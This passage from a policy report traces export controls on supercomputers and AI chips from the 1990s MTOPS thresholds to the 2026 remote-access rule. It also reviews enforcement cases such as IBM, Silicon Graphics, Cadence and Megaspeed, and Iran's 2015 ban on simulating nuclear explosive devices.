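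In August 2000 the White House reported that the national security agencies had found "no definitive line" between computers that were useful to a military and those that were not, so it chose a level that it considered enforceable for the next six months (White House, 2000). Industry expected eight-processor computers, rated at 26,000 MTOPS, to be widely available early the next year, so the administration set the limit slightly higher, at 28,000. A limit chosen this way has to rise whenever widely available computers get faster, whatever the military consequences.

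After the increase of early 2000, the computer industry's trade association, CCIA, still called the system "badly broken" and said its focus on MTOPS did not reflect the industry. By January 2001 President Clinton largely agreed and favoured ending this kind of control, but the 1997 law still required MTOPS for tier 3 and tier 4 countries (White House, 2001). His administration raised the limit, merged the first two tiers and left the decision on ending the controls to its successor. In May 2003 the House of Representatives voted 217 to 207 against repealing the 1997 provisions.

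### Linking ordinary computers

A limit on each machine has a basic weakness, which is that the buyer can connect several machines. As of August 2000 a computer needed a licence for China if its rating exceeded 28,000 MTOPS. GAO reported that a single processor rated at 6,100 MTOPS was due on the mass market that autumn. If ratings simply added up, five computers with one such processor each would have a combined rating of

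5 × 6,100 = 30,500 MTOPS

which is above the limit, although none of the five would need a licence.

Ratings do not simply add up, because linked computers have to divide the work and exchange results. In the heated rod example, five computers could each take one-fifth of the rod. After every time step, each would need the latest temperature at the edge of its neighbour's section before it could continue. The slower the network, the longer the computers wait. A more realistic version of the sum is

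number of computers > L ÷ (e × R)

where L is the licence limit, R the rating of each computer and e the share of the combined rating that the group delivers in practice. If e is one-third, the answer rises from five computers to 14. That is still a modest purchase, and connecting the computers added only 10% to 30% to their cost, according to analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory.

By then, clusters of linked computers had reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the new limit. The software for clusters was freely available, and universities around the world taught how to program them. GAO's report included a photograph of a cluster at a research centre in India, a tier 3 country. The Livermore analysts wrote that ignoring clusters "leads to a false sense of security". GAO concluded that a control system based on individual machines was ineffective.

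Clusters did have drawbacks. Officials at Los Alamos said they were harder to operate than to build, because without a manufacturer's software the staff had to schedule jobs and move data by hand. The Livermore analysts thought this would matter less in India and China, where skilled labour was cheap. Some calculations are also hard to split into parts that run at the same time, and for those a single fast machine remained valuable. A Defense Department analysis in October 2001 concluded that a cluster did not match a stand-alone high-performance computer.

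GAO used that analysis in 2002 to argue against raising the limit to 190,000 MTOPS, saying the increase would let countries of concern buy machines that they had struggled to build. This partly conflicts with its 2000 finding that clusters had made the limits ineffective. Even if buyers can largely get around a limit by using clusters, it can still deny them convenience, reliability and the ability to run problems that can't be divided among many machines. But this is a much smaller benefit than keeping a country from powerful computing altogether.

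### Whether anyone analysed the security effects

The 1997 law required an account of every militarily significant use of the newly decontrolled computers. The president's report of August 2000 mentioned 22. The 1998 Stanford follow-up study, from which officials had taken their information, listed 172 that ran on machines up to 28,000 MTOPS, including 47 between 20,000 and 28,000. The report did not discuss how any of them would affect American security. It said that most countries in tiers 2 and 3 had little relevant experience and were unlikely to put the computers to good military use. The Stanford researchers had written that they lacked the information to judge this.

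A more basic problem with the increase to 190,000 MTOPS was that it relied on a wrong forecast. The administration's report to Congress said ten companies would be selling 32-processor Itanium servers by early 2002. When GAO checked with the ten that May, only Unisys was making one. Others planned to wait until 2003 or later, or had no plans to make one, because there was little software or demand for such powerful servers. Officials had relied on what the industry told them, and senior Commerce officials said the department lacked the resources for a formal study of foreign availability. There was also little evidence that the old limit of 85,000 MTOPS had led to lost business. In 2001 Commerce received 16 licence applications for machines at or above that limit and approved all but one, including six for China. Japan, the other leading exporter, sold no such machines to China, Russia or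 India that year.

The United States had also acted alone. The other Wassenaar members' limit was still 28,000 MTOPS, and State Department officials worried that the move would make later agreements harder. The shared limit eventually rose to 190,000 MTOPS.

GAO found that the administration had ignored some of its own evidence. Another government assessment in 2001 had warned that foreign weapons programmes could become harder to monitor as they made wider use of powerful computers, because they might need fewer of the large-scale activities and live tests that outsiders can observe. Even controls that do not stop a programme can therefore help other governments notice it earlier.

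Commerce insisted that its review was thorough. The State Department acknowledged gaps in the justification but said they did not change the main finding that clusters had made computers impossible to control effectively. Defense officials doubted that a complete list of military uses was possible or worth having.

This last objection is reasonable. Defense Department data showed that computers at or below 190,000 MTOPS met 98% of the department's military computing needs, and many ordinary desktop computers of 2004 were rated at 6,000 to 12,000. Any limit high enough to allow normal trade would also have allowed most military computing. But the objection does not excuse the departments' failure to study particular countries. GAO was asking, in part, what China or Russia could do with the extra speed, and the departments could have tried to answer that without listing every use.

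### A new measure in 2006

Experts had agreed for years that MTOPS was a poor measure. It depended heavily on a processor's clock speed and ignored how quickly the processor could fetch data from memory. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006) adds that MTOPS overrated machines built from ordinary processors and had become hard to calculate, sometimes requiring a company's confidential design details. The United States and Japan proposed a replacement, which the Wassenaar members accepted in 2005 and the United States put into effect in April 2006.

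The new measure counts only arithmetic on 64-bit numbers, the high-precision format common in scientific simulation. For a computer with identical processors, the formula is

APP = W × R × n

where APP is adjusted peak performance, R is the number of trillions of operations each processor can do per second, n is the number of processors and W is a weight. The weight is 0.9 for vector processors, specialised designs that apply one instruction to a long row of numbers, and 0.3 for all others. The unit is the weighted teraflop (WT), and the new limit was 0.75 WT.

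In the bureau's guide, an ordinary processor that performs 5.2 billion operations a second rates 0.3 × 0.0052 = 0.00156 WT. A Cray supercomputer with 1,024 of these processors, joined by a specially designed network, rates about 1.6 WT, more than twice the limit. The guide also describes a cluster of small servers, each with four processors of the same speed, joined by ordinary Ethernet cables. Such a cluster with 256 servers would also have 1,024 processors, but it would rate 0.006 WT, less than 1% of the limit, because the rules count only one server.

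With the 2006 reform, the government therefore accepted that it could not control ordinary clusters and concentrated on specialised machines that few companies made. This was more honest than the old system and probably easier to enforce, but it allowed a country to assemble a great deal of computing power from parts that no limit covered.

GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) reviewed the change and found many of the old faults. Officials could not document why they had chosen 0.75. Since 2002, Commerce had issued licences with extensive conditions for 29 computers, and all but one would now need no licence. The Defense Department replied that such systems last only three to six years and that many of the 29 were becoming obsolete. GAO answered that a computer too old for the American government might still be useful to others. Defense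 also described the purpose of the controls more modestly than before, writing that they could not prevent an adversary from doing security-related work and could only limit access to the most efficient and reliable machines.

Some officials and advisers had considered controlling software instead of computers. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, suggested in 2001 that software controls were more reliable than MTOPS. Most of the government and industry officials GAO consulted in 2000 had been sceptical. They thought secrecy, export rules or commercial owners already protected the software that could be controlled, and that ordinary dual-use programs were too widely available to control. Open-weight models spread easily, as those ordinary programs do.

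### Chips and AI since 2022

In October 2022 BIS returned to strict performance thresholds, this time for chips used to train AI, and required a licence to send the most advanced ones to China. The measure was a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. Nvidia's A100 could perform 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scored 312 × 16 = 4,992, just above the limit of 4,800.

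Because large AI models need thousands of chips working together, the new rule at first covered a chip only if it could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia responded by making versions for China with slower connections. In October 2023 BIS dropped the connection test and added one for performance relative to a chip's size, partly to stop buyers from combining many smaller chips to the same effect.

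Chips are in some ways easier to control than the computers of the 1990s were, because very few companies can make the most advanced ones and the United States and its allies also restrict the equipment needed to produce them. But the pressure to relax the limits has returned. In January 2026 BIS began to consider, case by case, licences to export to China some chips rated as high as 21,000, more than four times the original threshold.

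### Training an emulator and running one

These thresholds affect training a neural network much more than using it. To make one prediction, a computer passes the input through the network once. To learn from one example, it makes a prediction, works out how much each parameter contributed to the error and adjusts them all, which takes roughly three times as much arithmetic. It then repeats this for every example, usually several times over. The ratio between the two is approximately

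training ÷ use = 3 × S × P ÷ n

where S is the number of training examples, P the number of passes through them and n the number of steps the user wants to predict. The General Physics Transformer's training data contained about 2.4 million snapshots. If training went through them ten times, it would take about three million times as much arithmetic as a 24-step forecast.

Even so, training this model took only four data-centre processors, far fewer than leading language models use. The larger PhysiX needed eight for a day, but it started from Nvidia's Cosmos, and Nvidia reported using 10,000 such processors over about three months to train the Cosmos models. Chip controls could make the Cosmos stage much harder for a developer in a restricted country, but the PhysiX researchers did not have to repeat it because Nvidia had published the weights. The Fraunhofer group's fine-tuning of Poseidon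 took 37 minutes on one processor.

Developers also need computers to produce the training data, which they do by running a conventional simulation code, usually with 64-bit arithmetic. The 2006 measure suits that work reasonably well, but it doesn't measure how well a chip runs emulators, which often work well with lower-precision numbers. Its formula gives a chip with no 64-bit arithmetic a score of zero, however fast the chip runs a neural network. The 2022 measure does count low-precision arithmetic, but a model with 385 million parameters is small enough to run on an ordinary gaming graphics card, including many well below the limit.

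## How well were the controls enforced?

American officials stopped a fair number of computer sales when they knew about them in advance. They did much worse when a seller never asked for a licence, and they usually could not tell what a buyer did with a computer after it arrived. Most of the evidence comes from the United States, where prosecutors brought the best-known cases and GAO published detailed reviews.

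### Sellers as screeners

The 1996 rules left American companies to judge whether a buyer in China or Russia was civilian or military. According to GAO, licence applications fell from 459 in the 1995 financial year to 125 in 1997, and approvals fell from 395 to 42. The Commerce Department refused one application in 1995 and six in 1997, and exporters withdrew the rest. GAO cautioned that the new rules might not explain the whole change.

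Between January 1996 and September 1997, American companies sold 77 computers above 2,000 MTOPS to China and 19 to India, all without individual licences. To help companies judge their customers, the Commerce Department published a list of warning signs and invited companies to ask when in doubt, but a company with no doubts had no reason to ask.

Companies also had to keep records of who ended up with each computer and report to the government every quarter. Almost 96% of exports needed no licence, so these reports were the government's main source of information on where the computers went. They were often incomplete. One company named a single intermediary although it used several resellers. Another supplied statements from its resellers instead of from the final users, and listed the purpose of several computers as "resale". A third company required its resellers by contract to identify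 the final users, so better records were evidently possible.

### The Russian laboratories

The first big failure became public in January 1997, when Russia's atomic energy minister, Viktor Mikhailov, announced that his ministry had bought powerful American computers for its nuclear weapons laboratories. *Testimony*, a statement by the Wisconsin Project, a research group that opposes the spread of nuclear weapons, describes the US government as shocked.

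In autumn 1996, Silicon Graphics, a Californian computer maker, sent four machines to the laboratory known as Chelyabinsk-70 without asking the US government for permission to sell them. At almost the same time, the government refused requests from IBM and Hewlett-Packard to sell similar computers to the same laboratory, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Russia's Nuclear Labs Get U.S. Supercomputers*.

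Silicon Graphics (1997) said it had shipped the computers to Chelyabinsk-70 on the understanding that they would be used for environmental research. This was a poor defence, because Chelyabinsk-70 was a nuclear weapons laboratory and the rules covered the buyer's activities as well as the computers' intended use. The company eventually pleaded guilty to two felony charges. The Wisconsin Project's *Chinese Missile Site Gets U.S. Supercomputer* reports that Silicon Graphics had also sent a computer about twice as powerful to China without a licence in spring 1996.

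IBM's Russian subsidiary asked for a licence, then sold other machines without one. USIS's *IBM Unit Fined $8.5 Million for Computer Exports to Russia* (1998) reproduces the Justice Department's account. The subsidiary began negotiating in early 1995 with a company acting for Arzamas-16, another nuclear weapons laboratory, and knew that the laboratory did research on nuclear explosives. In February 1996 IBM applied to export one computer. It planned to ship from Germany, so it also needed a German licence, which Germany refused in May.

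In the same month, the subsidiary began separate talks with a Russian affiliate of the laboratory's agent. Through that affiliate it sold 16 linked computers, which reached the laboratory in early October. In mid-October, the Commerce Department told IBM that it would not grant the original application. A seventeenth computer followed in February 1997.

The subsidiary had told IBM's headquarters that the machines were for oil field research, according to the Washington Post report *IBM Unit Admits It Made Illegal Sales* (Miller, 1998). Prosecutors said the parent company had done nothing wrong. The licensing process had twice produced the right decision, but the sale went ahead because employees in Moscow ignored the decisions and misled their company.

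It is hard to tell how much the computers helped Russia. John Pike, a defence analyst, told Miller that they were powerful but nowhere near the best available. The prosecutor said any computers were valuable to a laboratory so far behind in computing. Mikhailov said Russia would use them to keep its existing arsenal safe and reliable. That fits the Energy Department's 1998 view that faster computers would mainly give Russia more confidence in its stockpile.

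Russia at first refused to return the machines. In September 1999 the two governments announced a compromise, under which Russia moved 16 of them to a civilian computing centre, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. HPCs to Be Moved to Russian Civilian Center*. By then the weapons laboratory had had them for almost three years. Observers believed the computers were capable of 10,000 MTOPS, which was below the new limit of 12,300 MTOPS for civilian buyers that President Clinton had announced that July.

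### When officials saw the sales first

The advance notices that Congress introduced after these sales provide the best evidence that controls on computers had some effect. GAO found that companies gave notice of 938 sales between February 1998 and March 1999. Officials let 828 proceed, returned nine as incomplete, and required a licence application for the other 101.

Officials then approved 16 of the 101 applications, with conditions, and refused six. The Commerce Department returned the remaining 79 without a decision, either because the exporter asked it to or because the exporter had not supplied enough information. GAO treated these returns as effectively blocking the sales. On that basis, the notices stopped 85 sales, or about 9% of the total. Some of those buyers probably still got a less powerful computer, because in certain cases the exporter withdrew the application and supplied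 one below 2,000 MTOPS, which needed no licence. The Commerce Department had no system for tracking whether exporters applied again.

Nine of the 101 buyers had previously received powerful computers without a licence. Officials objected to the four in India because of sanctions imposed after the country's nuclear tests in May 1998, so the original sellers had not necessarily misjudged those customers. Officials thought the other five, in China and Israel, might have connections to military or weapons work that the sellers had either not found or not taken seriously.

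The Commerce Department, which issued the licences, raised three objections, while the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency raised 59 and the Defense Department 55. Commerce said agencies often did not object if another already had, which may explain part of the gap. Of the arms control agency's objections, 29 concerned Chinese telecommunications organisations that it believed had close ties to the military, which an American salesperson would have had difficulty discovering.

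### Whether the fines were large enough

The table shows the three main cases involving computers or chip-design software. The Cadence case is described below.

| Seller | Buyer | Sales | Settled | Company's penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM's Russian subsidiary | Arzamas-16 | 1996–97 | 1998 | $8.67 million |
| Silicon Graphics | Chelyabinsk-70 | 1996 | 2003 | $1.18 million |
| Cadence | National University of Defense Technology, China | 2015–21 | 2025 | More than $140 million |

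The fine on IBM's subsidiary was the legal maximum. BIS announced that the $182,000 civil part of Silicon Graphics's penalty was also the maximum, but that amount also covered illegal exports to Israel and missing reports on sales to China, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. BIS barred Silicon Graphics from exporting to Russia for three years, then suspended the ban on condition that the company committed no further violations there. IBM's subsidiary received a similar suspended ban of two years.

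A company that cared only about money would compare the profit from an illegal sale with the penalty and the chance of having to pay it. The sale is a bad bet if

chance of detection > profit ÷ penalty

IBM's subsidiary took in $2.1 million from the Russian sales and later paid $8.67 million in penalties. If a fifth of the revenue was profit, it gained $420,000, so the sales would lose money on average at any chance of detection above about 5%. On the same assumption, the threshold for Cadence, which made $45.3 million of illegal sales, was about 6%. Penalties of this size should therefore deter a company that expects even a 10% chance of detection.

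The sum leaves out the people who arrange the sale, who may earn a bonus or keep a job because of it while their employer pays the fine. Prosecutors and regulators sometimes pursued others involved. According to *Fines Assessed for Illegal Transshipment of Computers to Russia* (2002), a Texas company paid $40,000 for sending computers from Germany to Arzamas-16, and a Russian national agreed to pay $20,000 for arranging the transport of one shipment. Both amounts are small compared with the $2.1 million that the subsidiary received.

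### Checking a computer after delivery

Post-shipment verification is an official visit to check that an exported item is where it should be. The 1997 law required one for every computer above 2,000 MTOPS sold to a tier 3 country, even if the sale needed no licence. Inspectors recorded the serial number and address, and asked whether the use matched the stated purpose and whether anyone had remote access. They also looked for anything unusual, such as security that seemed too strict for a commercial building.

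In the first year companies exported 390 of these computers, and officials completed checks on 104 (27%). GAO reported in 1999 that all 104 checks were satisfactory. Of the 286 unchecked computers, 187 were in China, which did not allow such visits until June 1998. Commerce thought it futile to seek visits to computers that had arrived there earlier. Officials had not finished writing up one further visit, which found that a distributor had apparently sold two computers to a military user. Inspections could therefore detect that a computer had gone to the wrong place.

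Inspections were much less useful for detecting misuse when the computer was where it was supposed to be. Officials from the Energy Department's laboratories told GAO in 1998 that it was easy to conceal how a computer was being used. The inspectors had no training specific to computers. A proper check would have required experts to examine the data on the machine, which would have been expensive and intrusive.

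Some export licences could require the buyer to limit access, keep logs, accept visits at short notice or permit remote electronic monitoring. Commerce officials told GAO that they no longer reviewed logs, had made no short-notice visits and did no remote monitoring. They regarded this as the exporter's job. Britain, France and Germany did not let American officials inspect computers on their territory, but did the checks themselves and passed on the results.

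GAO looked at inspections again in 2004, this time for all dual-use goods. Between the 2000 and 2002 financial years, the Commerce Department approved 7,680 licences for countries of concern and attached conditions to 99% of them. It completed checks on 428, or about 6%. Of the companies that GAO spoke to in China, Hong Kong, India and Russia, 36% said the inspectors had not asked about the conditions or tried to verify them. Only five of the 25 companies that GAO visited had a copy of the conditions. Three-quarters of the officials who had carried out the checks said they lacked training in important technologies such as electronics and telecommunications.

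These figures allow a rough estimate. Suppose officials had chosen licences at random, and every inspector who asked about the conditions had spotted every breach. The chance of detecting a breach would then have been

0.056 × 0.64 ≈ 0.036

or about one in 28. The real chance was probably higher for suspicious buyers, because officials chose visits according to the item, the destination and the parties involved, and lower for everyone else. An unfavourable result also had limited consequences, since a company that failed a check could still get another licence.

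The method depends on checking a physical object at a specific address. Model weights can be on any number of computers at once, so finding one copy where it should be would reveal very little.

### Design software for a military university

Software cases can be prosecuted much like computer cases if there is a seller with a customer. Cadence Design Systems, a Californian company, makes electronic design automation tools, the software and hardware engineers use to design chips. The Commerce Department put China's National University of Defense Technology on the Entity List in 2015 for using American parts to build computers that the department believed supported nuclear explosive simulation, according to Bloomberg Law's *Cadence Design Admits to Illegally Supplying China, Pays Fine* (2025). Kharon, a research company, reports that Cadence sold the university $45.3 million of design tools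 and services between 2015 and 2021.

The tools went to front companies that represented the university, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Cadence to plead guilty and pay US$140mil to US for China sales* (2025). Cadence agreed to plead guilty to conspiracy to commit export control violations, and admitted that employees of its Chinese subsidiary had knowingly supplied organisations that develop supercomputers for China's military and nuclear weapons programmes. In July 2025 BIS (2025) imposed a $95 million penalty, and a parallel agreement with the Justice Department included $45 million in forfeitures.

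The Entity List removed the main difficulty of the 1990s, which was deciding whether a buyer was military. The government had named this buyer, but Cadence's sales continued for about six years, and another four years passed before the plea. As at IBM, the problem was in a subsidiary in the buyer's country.

Cadence's software is used to design chips, not to model explosions, so the government was trying to control simulation indirectly, through the tools used to design chips for the computers that would run it. A control this indirect also affects many ordinary chip designers. But the case shows that a software company's sales can leave records, such as contracts and payments, that investigators can trace even years later and that a free download would not leave.

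### Advanced chips through third parties

Chinese organisations on the Entity List kept getting restricted chips after the October 2022 controls. *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a finding by the Center for a New American Security that China's top nuclear weapons laboratory was one of them. Several Chinese AI companies also obtained chips through intermediaries. As with the Russian computers, knowing that a laboratory has the chips does not establish what it runs on them.

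The same analysis contains some evidence of delay, including a Chinese company that told investors its operations had stalled because it could not get "bottleneck equipment". CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*, which reviews the controls from 2022 to 2024, finds that the government underestimated how far developers could make up for weaker chips by using more of them. It calls this approach possibly "radically inefficient" but effective. Extra chips require more money, electricity and engineering time, so the controls burdened AI developers even where they did not prevent anything.

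China could also make some advanced chips itself. In September 2023 the phone maker Huawei released a handset with a 7-nanometre processor made by the Chinese manufacturer SMIC. Smaller numbers mean more advanced chips, and the American controls were meant to keep Chinese manufacturers from making chips more advanced than about 14 or 16 nanometres.

The largest inquiry of late 2026 is into Megaspeed International, a Singapore company that provides computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in South-East Asia. American officials suspect Megaspeed of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), an Associated Press report, gives the official timeline. The Commerce Department began investigating in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. The next month, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no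 sell" list, and American agents and Singapore police visited the company's sites. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. Singapore has confirmed investigating possible false declarations about servers that went through Singapore to Malaysia.

*Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites press reports that put Megaspeed's deals with Nvidia at $12 billion, more than 5,000 times the value of the IBM sales to Arzamas-16. Investigators have not established how many of the chips, if any, went to China illegally. In November 2026 the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the Commerce Department had been late to restrict Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed. President Trump suggested that the commerce secretary might have delayed to avoid a dispute with China. If so, the enforcement problem was partly diplomatic, and better inspections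 would not have solved it.

### Renting a computer in another country

A buyer who rents computing power over the internet does not need to import chips. For nearly twenty years, the American government held that providing cloud computing was not an export, according to Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*. The Chinese speech-recognition company iFlytek could not buy Nvidia's A100 chips under the 2022 controls but could still rent access to them through third parties, according to CSIS's *Addressing Gaps in U.S. Export Controls*. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls remote access a "path of least resistance" for organisations that cannot import the chips.

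In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to let BIS regulate this kind of access directly. The Senate had not passed it when BIS issued its own rule, which took effect on 19 November. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. The rule also repealed the 2025 entry for the weights of certain AI models.

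The rule restricts the chips rather than treating renting as an export, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides more than a certain amount of computing to companies from Macau or from countries under an American arms embargo. A company counts as Chinese, for example, if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China.

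The limit is 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, the speed-times-bits measure from the 2022 chip rules. The number of chips that reaches it is

12,000,000 ÷ score per chip

Nvidia's A100 scores 4,992, so the limit is about 2,400 of them. For a chip that scores 21,000, it is about 570. The limit applies to the total in a single data centre or across several that share work as one system. The restriction can also apply if a data centre's use changes after the chips arrive. Recommendation systems for online shops and social media are exempt.

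Data centres that already exceeded the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". This gives BIS some leverage over foreign companies, since they will need more chips to stay competitive. The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters are exempt from this requirement if the exporter files reports.

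### Doubts about policing the rule

The rule depends on what suppliers know, as the 1996 computer rules did. A chip supplier has to consider who will rent time from a data centre that may not have opened yet. A data centre has to find out who ultimately owns each customer, with "robust due diligence" on direct and indirect ownership. IBM's headquarters did not learn the truth about one customer from its own subsidiary, so a foreign data centre with hundreds of customers may well struggle to check them all.

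Inspections will also be less informative than they were in the 1990s. An inspector who visits a data centre in Malaysia can confirm that every chip is where the licence says, but this does not show whether the customer is a Malaysian bank or a Chinese weapons contractor. That evidence is in contracts, accounts and usage records. BIS would need regular access to these or would have to trust the operators' reports. Its predecessor had stopped reviewing computer logs by 1998.

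Morrison Foerster also considers some of the rule's claims about earlier arrangements with Chinese customers open to legal challenge. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* notes a widely perceived gap in BIS's authority over remote access, which the House bill was meant to close. The new rule regulates the chips instead, which BIS clearly has the power to do, but that leaves it with fewer ways to act against an operator that already has all the chips it wants.

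BIS also stated that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes an expert at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen this happen before. BIS will have to interpret and enforce a rule that it has publicly disowned, while the Treasury and the Commerce Department disagree about how the Megaspeed case was handled. However, the Treasury has long experience of tracing ownership for financial sanctions, the skill this rule most needs.

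The limit is far above what the physics models described earlier require. Even if each of the four processors used for the General Physics Transformer scored 21,000, the total would be 84,000, less than 1% of the limit. At the same score, the eight used for PhysiX would reach 1.4% of it. A Chinese company could rent that much computing without bringing a data centre near the limit, unless the data centre already served many similar customers. The 10,000 processors that Nvidia used for Cosmos would total about 50 million even at the A100's score, more than four times the limit. The rule could therefore make it harder to train such a model on rented chips.

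## Has any agreement forbidden simulation itself?

Export controls restrict who can obtain programs and computers, but usually not what the owners calculate with them. Governments have occasionally tried to limit simulation itself. In 2015 Iran agreed not to simulate nuclear explosive devices. Two decades earlier, India and Indonesia had asked for a worldwide limit on such simulation in the nuclear test ban treaty, but the countries with nuclear weapons refused.

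### What Iran agreed to

The 2015 Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action eased sanctions on Iran in return for limits on its nuclear programme. Iran made the agreement with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union, and UN Security Council resolution 2231 includes it as an annex. Most of the limits concern uranium and reactors, but Section T of the agreement's first annex deals with weapon design. In the text published by NTI, an American non-profit that works to reduce nuclear risks, Iran promises not to engage in "designing, developing, acquiring, or using computer models to simulate nuclear explosive devices".

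This ban went further than an export control because it also covered programs that Iranian engineers wrote themselves and never exported. Like the American munitions entry on nuclear detonations, its scope depended on what a program models. Iran could keep general simulation codes but not use them to simulate a nuclear weapon.

Section T also banned certain detonation systems, diagnostic cameras and neutron sources. Some of this equipment has civilian uses. *There Is No Crisis in JCPOA Section T* (Blanc, 2017) notes that oil exploration laboratories work with similar detonation systems. Iran could therefore ask the Joint Commission, a body made up of the eight parties, to approve the detonation systems or cameras for non-nuclear purposes, under monitoring. Computer models had no such exception, presumably because simulating a nuclear weapon has no civilian purpose, so a researcher with a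 borderline calculation had no formal way to get it approved in advance.

Many of the agreement's other limits were due to ease after 10 to 15 years. Section T had no expiry date, according to *Preventing Iranian nuclear weapons work*, a Brookings commentary from autumn 2017.

### The 2017 dispute over inspections

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was responsible for checking that Iran complied with the agreement. Section T doesn't mention the agency, although the section just before it, on other ways of enriching uranium, requires Iran to give inspectors access. In September 2017 Yukiya Amano, then head of the IAEA, told Reuters that "our tools are limited" when asked whether the agency could verify Section T. According to VietNamNet's *IAEA chief calls for clarity on disputed section of Iran nuclear deal*, which carried the interview, Russia held that the agency had no authority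 over the section. Western governments and the agency disagreed.

President Trump had to decide by mid-October whether to certify the agreement to Congress again, so critics quickly took up the remark. Nikki Haley, the US ambassador to the UN, said the parties needed a common understanding of the terms if the deal was to mean anything, according to Iran Watch's *Ambassador Haley on IAEA Inspections* (2017).

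Blanc, then at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argued that the IAEA clearly had a mandate. The agreement, resolution 2231 and the agency's board had all given it the job of verifying Iran's nuclear commitments, and the agency's August 2017 report named Section T among the commitments it was monitoring. The agency reportedly thought its ordinary inspection powers would cover 90% to 95% of the work. For the rest, it could use the agreement's general procedure for access to suspicious sites.

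Under that procedure, the agency first told Iran what concerned it and asked for an explanation. If the answer was unsatisfactory, it could request access. The two sides then had 14 days to settle the matter, after which the Joint Commission had seven days to decide what Iran should do, and Iran had three days to do it. The longest delay was therefore

14 + 7 + 3 = 24 days

Five of the Commission's eight members could decide, so Iran, Russia and China could not block a request that the other five supported.

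Blanc had the stronger argument about the mandate. The argument about means is harder to settle, especially for modelling. The procedure starts from a suspicion about a particular place, where inspectors of uranium work can look for material and machinery. A calculation may leave only computer files, which can be moved elsewhere well within 24 days.

According to Blanc, the IAEA's technical managers wanted Iran to declare any earlier work or equipment that Section T now banned, and wanted the parties to agree on technical specifications for suspicious equipment. Blanc expected an Iranian declaration to be incomplete and misleading, and worried that a list of specifications would in effect license anything just below the limits. Neither change would have done much about modelling. Inspectors can return to a declared camera and see how its owner is using it, but they could not learn about new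 calculations from a list of past ones.

The Brookings commentary, whose author also supported the agreement, acknowledges that inspections under Section T would follow evidence of cheating rather than take place regularly. Its author saw the ban's breadth as an advantage. Because Iran had no accepted use for the banned items without the Commission's approval, other governments would not have to prove its intent. That works well for a detonation system in a warehouse, but investigators would still have to show that a computer model represented a nuclear weapon.

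### Evidence from published papers

The most detailed public accusation about modelling came from the Institute for Science and International Security, a private American research group. In *Iran's Likely Violations of Section T*, Gorwitz, Giveh and Albright (2024) surveyed several hundred recent Iranian scientific publications and examined 157 closely. They concluded that Iran was disregarding the ban on modelling and probably violating it, under the cover of academic research. They also wrote that Iranian researchers had saved time by modifying open-source codes.

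The papers are reasonable evidence that Iranian scientists had relevant skills. They are weaker evidence of a breach, because Gorwitz and colleagues selected them for their possible relevance to weapons, and much of the modelling also has civilian or non-nuclear military uses. Gorwitz and colleagues regard those uses as cover stories but concede that such stories are often hard to assess. By 2017, American intelligence agencies had repeatedly reaffirmed their view that Iran stopped its weapons programme in 2003.

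A simple calculation illustrates the difficulty. Suppose a country's scientists publish 10,000 simulation papers, of which ten support a weapons programme. A careful reviewer flags eight of those ten, but also wrongly flags 5% of the innocent papers, which is about 500. The chance that a flagged paper is really weapons work is then

8 ÷ (8 + 500) ≈ 1.6%

These numbers are invented, and a government with other intelligence could do much better. But when the banned work is rare and resembles much ordinary science, even a good reviewer will raise mostly false alarms.

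### What happened to the ban

President Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement in 2018. In 2025, after the United States and Iran failed to agree on how to restore it, the UN sanctions suspended under the agreement came back into force, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Section T had no expiry date, but that did not protect it, because its ban depended on the rest of the agreement. Iran is still a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which forbids it to make nuclear weapons but doesn't mention computer models.

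Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and Iran then suspended its cooperation with the IAEA. It has since let inspectors visit some undamaged sites but not the bombed ones. The agency's board voted on 9 September 2026 to report Iran to the Security Council, where Russia and China are likely to block any action.

Computer modelling has had little place in the public argument since then. After Iran and the United States signed a preliminary peace deal in June 2026, the IAEA's current head, Rafael Grossi, said that Iran's pledge not to build a weapon would need "very strong" verification, according to Al-Monitor's *UN says Iran nuclear pledge needs 'very strong' verification* (2026). *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says* (Kelly, 2026) reports that Grossi's first aim was to check whether the agency's seals were intact and whether any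 material was missing. The agency estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60% before the conflict. The uranium is a reasonable priority because it is a more urgent danger than modelling and inspectors can weigh it.

Even these checks have stalled. In November, Iran told the agency that monitoring talks could not proceed while the country was under threat of attack, according to the Associated Press report *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed while it is under threat* (2026).

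### The demand for a wider test ban

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, negotiated in Geneva from January 1994 to August 1996, forbids "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion". *Unfinished Business* (Johnson, 2009), a history by a researcher who followed the talks in person, describes several attempts to make the treaty cover more than explosions.

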